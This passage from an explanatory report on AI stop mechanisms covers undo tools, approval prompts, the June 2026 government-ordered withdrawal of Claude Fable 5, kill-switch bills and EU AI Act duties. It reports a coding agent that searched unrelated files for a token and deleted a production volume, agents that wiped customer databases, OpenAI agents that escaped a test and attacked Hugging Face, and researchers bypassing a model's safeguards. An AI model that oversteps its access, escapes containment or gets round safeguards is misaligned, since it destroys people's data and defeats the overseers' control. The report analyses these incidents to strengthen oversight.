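| The agent searched other files and found a token | Restricting the agent to the files for its task, and keeping tokens off the disk | Some tasks need a token |
| The token allowed deletion | A token for domain settings only | The provider has to offer one |
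| The API accepted the request without asking anyone | Approval on the owner's phone, with the volume's name and "production" in the message | The owner may approve without reading |
| The volume disappeared at once | A 48-hour delay | Somebody must notice and cancel in time |
| The backups disappeared from view | A copy with another provider | Changes since the last copy are missing |
| PocketOS went back three months | Point-in-time restore from a log outside the volume | The service keeps the history for a limited time |
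| The support ticket waited | A named person responsible for data loss, and a deadline | Somebody must be on duty at weekends |

The mechanisms in the first three rows would have prevented the deletion, while those in the later rows would have reduced its effects. The later mechanisms cover more cases, because they work just as well if an employee or an attacker deletes the data. But if the agent had sent the customer records to a stranger, only the earlier mechanisms could have helped, because restoring a backup doesn't undo a disclosure.

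### Rewinding the agent's workspace

Researchers are trying to make undo a general feature of the environments agents work in. GoEX, a prototype that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, let people judge an agent's action after seeing its result. It let them undo reversible actions and limited the possible damage from irreversible ones.

A database's own undo covers only part of what an agent changes. In June 2026, DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, released two open-source systems for restoring the rest. StateFork gives developers a common way to save, branch and restore an agent's whole computing environment, and Waypoint carries out these operations at the operating-system level. Undo also helps the agent do its job. An agent repairing a broken web app could try one fix, return to the saved state and try another. The researchers present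 this as support for safe and fast exploration.

Such tools restore only the machine the agent works on. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume took effect on Railway's computers, so rewinding the developer's machine would not have brought the volume back. Remote services need to provide their own undo, or the agent's software has to hold back requests to them until someone has reviewed the results on the local copy. Railway holds back changes made in its dashboard, collecting them into a batch that the user can inspect and discard. This saved the forum user's database in May.

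### Do approval prompts work?

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. One objection is that this slows them down and that people soon stop reading the prompts. A Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click in 2022, and developers see prompts all day. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report wrote that the new generation of coders set their agents to confirm everything automatically, though one comment cannot show how common this is.

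Suppose that an agent runs 240 commands in an afternoon, two of which are irreversible.

| Policy | Prompts | Time at 15 seconds each | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every command | 240 | 60 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ask only before irreversible commands | 2 | 30 seconds | 2 seconds |

A developer who has to approve everything can save 56 minutes by not reading the prompts, and this will do no harm for 238 of the 240, which reinforces the habit. With only two prompts, rushing saves almost no time. Asking only before irreversible actions therefore makes people more likely to read the question, and it also lets the agent work faster.

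Requiring approval only for irreversible commands depends on identifying them correctly, which is difficult. A command that starts a harmless-looking script may run a deletion on the script's two-hundredth line, and a developer who sees only the first command will approve it. The service that receives the deletion request is a better place for the approval prompt, because it has the actual request and can tell whether the target is a production volume. Delayed deletion and restore points also reduce the number of prompts, since they make many otherwise irreversible actions reversible, so those actions need no approval.

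Some deletions should be immediate and permanent. A company that has accidentally stored customers' medical records in the wrong place may not want them to stay there for another 48 hours. It needs a way to skip the delay, but skipping it should require a person's approval through a channel the agent cannot use.

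## A government orders a model withdrawn: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. In most of the earlier cases, the system's owner decided whether to stop it, but here a government decided, using export controls because the United States has no law on stopping AI systems.

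Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

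| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Friday 12 June | The government's directive arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

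A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

Perez analyses a stop by asking what someone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

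### How a partial order became a total one

The directive barred "any foreign national" from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it could either switch the models off for everyone or leave them on for people the order excluded.

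Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America. Better nationality checks might not have helped much either. If a model had 50 million foreign users and a check identified 99% of them, 500,000 would still have access, and the order made no exception for them. An AI company may also know which firm holds a business account but not which employee is using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, such controls could mean collecting passports on a very large scale.

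Nationality was also a poor match for the danger, because a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The government probably chose nationality because export controls regulate foreign access, which made it a convenient legal category, though a bad technical one. California's later ban on driverless Waymos on freeways was easier to apply because Waymo's software already distinguishes freeways from city streets.

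Mythos 5 returned under a more practical category, a list of approved organisations, so Anthropic could restore access without having to classify every member of the public. If the government had allowed a few days in June to draw up such a list, some of the defenders might have kept the model throughout.

### Who had the authority

The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, according to Perez. An executive order on AI from earlier that month does not provide one. It does not specify who may halt a model in use, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory approval of models before release.

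The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI delayed the release under protest. The government's request rested on voluntary agreements, so another company could have refused it. Anthropic had to obey its directive, but the text was not published, so its customers could not tell what the directive covered or what would end it.

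Anthropic complied the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the directive did not meet that standard. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the eventual settlement as a fragile truce.

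### What evidence justified the order

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders have to infer its case, but the case is a reasonable one. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and somebody had bypassed them within days of the release. Officials may not have known that Friday evening how much more the method could unlock. The withdrawal was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

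Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration of the exploit, even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could have used any of the others.

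The company had a large commercial interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was less complete than its second. It described the demonstration as finding minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code.

Anthropic also warned that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. That follows if any bypass at all justifies a withdrawal. It does not follow if the government acts only on serious ones, but neither side had an agreed measure of seriousness. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

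- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first. Governments as well as companies could use such a scale to set escalation thresholds. But the companies drafting it sell AI models, so regulators would need to decide what score triggers a stop.

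Uncertainty can justify a short stop even if it does not justify a long one. Suppose a withdrawal costs users $20 million a day and a major attack would cost $10 billion. A 19-day stop costs $380 million, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an attack by at least 3.8 percentage points. A two-day stop for urgent tests costs $40 million, so it has to lower the probability by only 0.4 points. With these invented figures, a government that knows little should order a brief stop that expires unless the tests show a reason to extend it.

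### Whose knowledge counted

Anthropic writes that it spent thousands of hours before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and that nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon researchers knew about their own method, but the government's letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and it had to guess which report had prompted the order.

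The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. It is not publicly known whether the department consulted the testers before sending the letter. If it did not, it overlooked its most relevant expertise. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, although some of them might have helped investigate the bypass.

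The model's return depended more on evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. Perez notes that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, conditional return.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon method gave attackers nothing new, programmers have had to put up with these false alarms for little gain in security.

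### Where someone can halt an AI service

Withdrawing a model is only one way to stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes stops at several levels, from hardware to software. Each level has an owner who can carry out the stop, and who may not be the model's developer. The table applies this idea to a commercial chatbot or agent and lists typical owners and side effects.

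| Level | Narrow and broad stops | Typical owner | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Disconnect one chip, or many | Cloud provider or AI company | Other work on the same chips stops, and the model may continue on different ones |
| Data centre | Shut down some of the machines, or the whole building | Data centre operator | Unrelated customers lose their services |
| Network | Block one internet address, or cut the links between many | Network provider, or the organisation under attack | Innocent users of a blocked address lose access, and an attacker can move to another |
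| Model access | Suspend one account, or withdraw the model | AI developer, and cloud companies that resell the model | Every product built on the model stops or has to switch |
| Tools | Block one *harness*, the program through which a model runs commands, or all of them | Maker or user of the tool | Agents lose the ability to act, although the model can still answer questions |

The June stop cut off access to the model, and even that involved several companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and Anthropic had to re-enable it on each one after the controls ended.

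In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks stopping a system everywhere would be almost impossible. He also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, because they lose money and an advantage over competitors when they shut down a product.

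Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a shutdown switch that needs no command. Each data-centre chip would receive a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if the message failed to arrive. This would work even if a rogue system could block an order to stop. But a fault in the authorities' network would shut down every chip that depended on it, including those serving hospitals. The design would therefore need backup senders and a longer grace period for essential services.

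Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering a stop, an official has to find out where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify the result. In June the government knew which company to contact but did not choose the least disruptive mechanism.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own test. Until then, even an official with full authority to shut down the model would not have known which developer to call, so only Hugging Face could act in time.

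### When a model goes dark

Organisations that rely on a model for their work lose part of their capacity when it is withdrawn. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to have a plan.

The June 2026 withdrawal was a mild test because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Organisations would find it much harder to cope with the withdrawal of a model they had used for a year.

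Suppose a hospital group sends 1,200 discharge letters a day. A model drafts them, and a doctor takes three minutes to check each one. Then a government orders the model withdrawn.

| Way of working | Minutes per letter | Staff hours a day | Additional staff, at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 3 | 60 | – |
| Second model that the hospital has already tested | 4 | 80 | 2 or 3 |
| Doctors write the letters themselves | 15 | 300 | 30 |

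Few hospitals could find 30 more doctors for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The second model solves most of the problem, but only if the hospital tests it in advance. A hospital with a rule like Michigan's six-month silent trial could not approve a replacement during an emergency.

The best replacement depends on what the hospital expects to lose. An older model from the same developer would have been enough in June, when the order named only two models, but it would be useless if a government shut down the developer's whole service. A model from a second company would still work in that case, unless the same government restricted both companies, as Washington did in June. An *open-weight model*, which the hospital can download and run on its own computers, does not depend on any developer's servers, but it may be less capable, and the hospital has to maintain it.

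How much preparation a service needs also depends on how long its work can wait. A benefits office can probably leave new applications for two days while its staff switch over. An ambulance dispatcher needs a fallback that works immediately, which in practice means staff who regularly do the job without the model.

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half finished. An agent moving a clinic's bookings to a new system, for example, may have cancelled the old appointments but not yet created the new ones. A developer can safely stop such an agent at the end of a step or at a saved point that staff can return to. Even with a 90-minute deadline, a developer could refuse new tasks immediately and let most running ones reach such a point. Immediate cut-off makes sense when the agent itself is causing the harm, but nobody alleged that Fable 5 was doing so.

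### Proposals in Washington

The first of several bills came six weeks after the directive. On 23 July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which had one Democratic and one Republican sponsor. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover commercial models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

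These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, and suspend individual accounts, users or patterns of use. The last requirement would allow narrower stops than the one in June. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users and confirm that it had obeyed. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

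A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the stop would remain in force. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. This process is much closer to what Anthropic asked for than the June directive was, although the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

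The bill might not have covered either of that summer's emergencies. The Secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A bypass that researchers demonstrated but that caused no known harm does not clearly qualify. The attack on Hugging Face fits better, but the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lawyers could argue over whether a test continues after the agents have left it. The simplest fix would be to apply the exclusion only while a system's effects stay inside the test environment.

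The bill does address dependence on a model. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider gradual measures, including slowing the model down, disabling a single ability, and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published an interview in which Lieu pressed for the bill to pass before the end of the year. It was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. The same applies to Senate bill 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues include among the proposals to require kill switches, and to two House bills that McEachran describes. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would have the government's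 standards institute write guidance on controlling AI agents. The AI Emergency Button Act followed on 24 September.

### California and Britain

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that revived an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff requirement and independent audits, but gave nobody the power to stop a model (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The four experts named five days later came from universities, research institutes and the technology industry. They were also to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

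The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut a model down.

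| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state government |
| When | After a covered incident | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Proof that the stop works | Audit or inspection after an order | Demonstration and verification beforehand |
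| Status | In committee in mid-September | No legal force until the legislature passes a law |

Testing the procedure beforehand is better, and the test should include stops narrower than a full withdrawal. Anthropic could withdraw a model from everybody but could not carry out the narrower stop the government had asked for.

California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A state order could have effects far outside California, as the Waymo freeway ban did. An AI developer that could not reliably tell Californian users from others might have to withdraw its model everywhere.

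The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the refusal, and its headline suggests the reasoning that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overtake Britain anyway. A British switch could do little about a model running in an American data centre, but it could cut off a dangerous service to British users or stop one hosted in Britain. British organisations also remain exposed to other governments' decisions. They lost Fable 5 in June because of an American order, so a British hospital needs a fallback whether or not its own government has a switch.

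## What the law requires: logs, stop buttons and suspension duties

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law that deals with stopping AI systems. This law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include safety components in products such as medical devices, and software for eight sensitive areas, including education, policing and employment. A typical example is a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company that develops and sells the program is the *provider*, and an employer that uses it is a *deployer*.

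### When the duties begin

The rules on logging and human oversight were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers mainly cited delays in the technical standards and in creating national authorities to enforce the rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the postponement covers AI used in employment. According to the legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main new duties in August 2026 were to inform users and to mark AI-generated content.

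| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin, along with national authorities' powers over dangerous systems |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, oversight and deployer duties begin for the eight sensitive areas, including CV screening |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties begin for AI in regulated products |
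| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties in Articles 72 and 73 to monitor a system after sale and report serious incidents were not postponed, and have formally applied since August 2026. They can have little effect yet, though, because the provisions that define a high-risk system have been postponed.

Many existing tools will also be exempt from the rules after 2027. If a provider sells the first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without the required logs or stop procedure until it changes the design significantly. The exemption may not last long for a tool in active development, but it gives providers a reason to put off major improvements. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying, in 2030.

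### One CV-screening tool, step by step

The Act's duties form a chain in which each person depends on somebody else having acted earlier.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the tool | Nobody can reconstruct why the tool rejected an applicant |
| 14 | Provider | Design the tool so that people can oversee and stop it | The employer may notice a fault but have no safe way to halt the tool |
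| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and employer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Later checks have no data |
| 26(5) | Employer | Monitor the tool, report risks and suspend use | The faulty tool goes on rejecting people |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and review experience from all customers | Faults too small for one employer to notice continue |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | The authorities cannot protect applicants at other employers |

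Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 12*, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the employer's monitoring during use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, so the provider of a CV tool has to work out which events are relevant. A useful log would contain at least the software version, each applicant's score, the cut-off score, and what the recruiter did next.

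Under Article 14, the people overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the tool "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build these measures into the tool or describe them for the employer to carry out.

The second option is weak. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that employers must follow the instructions for use and appoint competent overseers with the necessary authority, but that these duties do not clearly oblige them to set up complex oversight measures. Suppose the provider's stop procedure relies on the employer holding every rejection email for a day. An employer that sends the emails at once removes the only chance to stop them, and could still argue that it complies with the Act.

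The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for recruitment. An applicant rejected by the tool in January may learn in September that the tool marks down people with career breaks. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law requires keeping them longer. California, by contrast, makes police keep the first draft of an AI-written report for as long as they keep the final report.

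If an employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez calls this kind of trigger self-judging, because the employer decides whether the conditions for suspension are met. The employer also monitors the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those require staff to look out for crashes and missing files, but not to compare results for men and women, the employer may never find a reason to suspend.

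Even a diligent employer may have too few applicants to detect a problem. Suppose a tool passes 30% of men on to an interview but only 24% of equally qualified women, and that ten women apply to one employer each month. In six months, about 14 of 60 women get through instead of 18. A shortfall at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence against the tool. If the provider pools the logs of 50 such employers, 720 of 3,000 women get through instead of 900, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring the tool across employers, but it can make this calculation only if the employers kept their logs and shared them.

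The provider has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines serious incidents to include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a CV tool could therefore count, even if nobody is physically hurt. It is less clear how providers should apply the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the overview appeared.

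Reports normally go to a national authority. If the same company developed both the CV tool and the general-purpose model inside it, the reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which can order the company to explain the system and retain relevant data. A national authority that suspects a breach involving such a tool has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

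### Terms that still need standards

Articles 12 and 14 set goals, and technical standards are supposed to turn these goals into requirements that an engineer can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards in a joint committee whose members come mostly from industry. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected those for high-risk systems in the fourth quarter of 2026. If they appear by the end of that year, providers of CV tools will have 11 months to apply them. If the process fails, the Commission can issue its own specifications.

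The standards need to define what counts as a relevant event. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, software versions and errors are not enough. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what or from how people exercised oversight, and these records don't capture either.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many hospitals could show that the override took place, but far fewer could show what was on the doctor's screen or whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct these facts afterwards if the system did not record them at the time. For the CV tool, this means recording whether the recruiter saw the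 rejected applicants and whether the rejection emails had already gone out.

The Act does not define a safe state either. For a CV tool, it should mean switching off the ranking and also holding unsent rejections and sending new applications to a person, because an application left in a halted system past the closing date is effectively rejected. A safe state also becomes harder to reach with time, since recruiters can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is open but not once somebody else has signed the contract.

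### Who may order a halt

Perez finds that under the Act, the provider builds the stop button and the employer's overseer may use it, but no public authority can order anyone to press it. After an evaluation, however, a national authority can require the provider or employer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and the definition of a recall includes disabling the system's use.

An authority can therefore end the use of a CV tool, but it may first give the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem, and it can impose its own measures only if the company fails to act. In that time, a tool that screens 500 applications each working day would process 7,500. This delay may be tolerable for a problem that took months to discover, as long as the employer reopens the affected cases, but it is far too long for a system that causes serious harm within minutes.

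The Act also sets out who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the tool has stopped. It doesn't specify who may restart the tool or on what evidence, so an employer could suspend it and switch it back on the next day after a reassuring email from the provider. The hospital committee in Michigan had no restart rule for its sepsis alerts either.

Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. If an employer sells the tool to others under its own name, or substantially modifies it, the employer normally becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the software on its servers, but it only has to give the new provider information, technical access and other help, mainly for showing that the system meets the rules. The Act gives it no specific duty to help stop the tool.

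Applicants have the least influence over a halt. They have a right to know that the employer used a high-risk system on them and to have its role in the decision explained. They can also complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Perez thinks it right that a person contesting a single decision can have it explained and reconsidered without halting the whole system. But if many rejected applicants notice the same pattern before the employer does, they cannot require anyone to investigate it.

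### Why agents fit the rules badly

The coding agents that deleted Replit and Cursor customers' databases would probably not count as high-risk, because software development is not one of the Act's eight sensitive areas. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act will therefore not require a stop button for many of them.

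They also doubt that a stop button or rollback would always help. Designers of a kill switch that trips on certain events must foresee those events, which is difficult when agents work in new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an agent takes an irreversible action. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

The objection to kill switches is strongest against automatic ones, because a person can press a manual switch without having foreseen the agent's alarming behaviour, if they notice it in time. The objection to rollback fits the PocketOS case, where restoring an old database caused new errors. But requiring approval before irreversible actions and delaying deletions reduce the number of actions that a rollback would have to undo. The case against Article 14 is therefore mainly that a stop alone is insufficient for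 agents, rather than that stops are useless.

Stopping an agent at one level may also leave it active at another. Perez points out that stopping the model does not recall commands it has already issued, and that an agent cut off from one tool may try another. None of the laws he examined provides for stopping an agent at several places at once.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI in 2026 and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stops. Three of these target a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four (another Korean law, two Chinese measures and a Californian law) mostly restrict a service or its use. The Californian law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer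 has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

Seven out of forty overstates the scarcity somewhat. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which includes a duty to end a conversation. Counted as one entry, they would raise the share to seven in 28, or a quarter. Perez also leaves out older laws on activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and so excludes the powers that California used against Cruise and Waymo. An official who wants to stop an AI system may well find a usable power in transport or medical law. The shortage is worst for general-purpose software, which has no regulator of its own.

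California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the office that receives the report must do with it. American kill-switch bills would add a power to order a stop, but none has become law.

Korea and Vietnam do give public authorities a direct power over running systems.

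| | EU AI Act | Korea, Article 60 | Vietnam, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From December 2027 for CV tools | Since 2020 | Since 1 March 2026 |
| Who can call for a stop | The employer and its overseer; the authority only through a recall or similar order | The head of any central government agency | The competent state agency; developers and providers must also act themselves |
| What justifies it | Reason to think there is a risk | Imminent harm to life or body | A serious incident |
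| Must the system have a stop function? | Yes, if high-risk | No, the minister may only recommend it | Not stated |
| Rule on restarting | None | None | None, but the agency can require a reassessment |

In Korea, a company that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has good cause not to. The threshold is clear, and officials do not have to prove a breach first. But Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and none in particular has to prepare to use it. A company could also receive contradictory requests, or a forged one, and would have to check quickly whether the sender had the authority. A company that had never built a shutdown function might cite that as good cause for not complying.

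Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system, users must record and report what happened, and the state agency can step in when necessary. The weakness is that somebody usually has to be harmed first. A transitional rule lets the authority suspend systems that were already running when the law took effect if they pose a risk of serious harm, so these can be easier to stop than newer ones.

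Neither article would help much with the biased CV tool. The tool threatens nobody's life, so Korea's emergency power does not apply. In Vietnam, the authorities would first have to treat the discrimination as a serious incident. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

### What AI developers promise

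The leading developers' own safety frameworks deal mainly with decisions before release. Perez compared the versions that were current in early October 2026:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios, which depend on what its competitors do.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) requires it to withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.
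- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards.

None of the three commits its company to halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's commitment to halt development also turned out to be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026 the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It continued developing the model, but paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments.

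Companies have stopped models despite these gaps. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the day it received the government's directive, and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o without being ordered to. But outsiders lack a commitment they could use to know when to expect a stop and to object if it did not happen.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. The company judges whether the risks are acceptable, but the Commission has a separate legal power to require a withdrawal, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

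The most practical provision is in Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which requires developers to describe how to roll a system back and turn off its features, including how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. A hospital or bank could use those times in its own emergency plans. But the standard does not require anyone to build the means to stop a system.

### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

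Logs of a CV tool contain personal data, and European data protection law requires companies to keep such data no longer than necessary. The EU's amendments to the AI Act left that law in place. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives an employer a legal reason to keep them for that long. After that, the employer needs another legal reason, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim.

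Once logs exist, people can also demand them for purposes unrelated to oversight. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by news publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The duty to keep preserving new logs ended that September, but for months users who had no part in the lawsuit could not count on OpenAI erasing the conversations they deleted.

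The order shows why a promise to delete data later protects people less than not recording it. But if OpenAI had erased the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, nobody could examine its decision not to call the police. Employers and developers can reduce this conflict between privacy and oversight in several ways, each with drawbacks.

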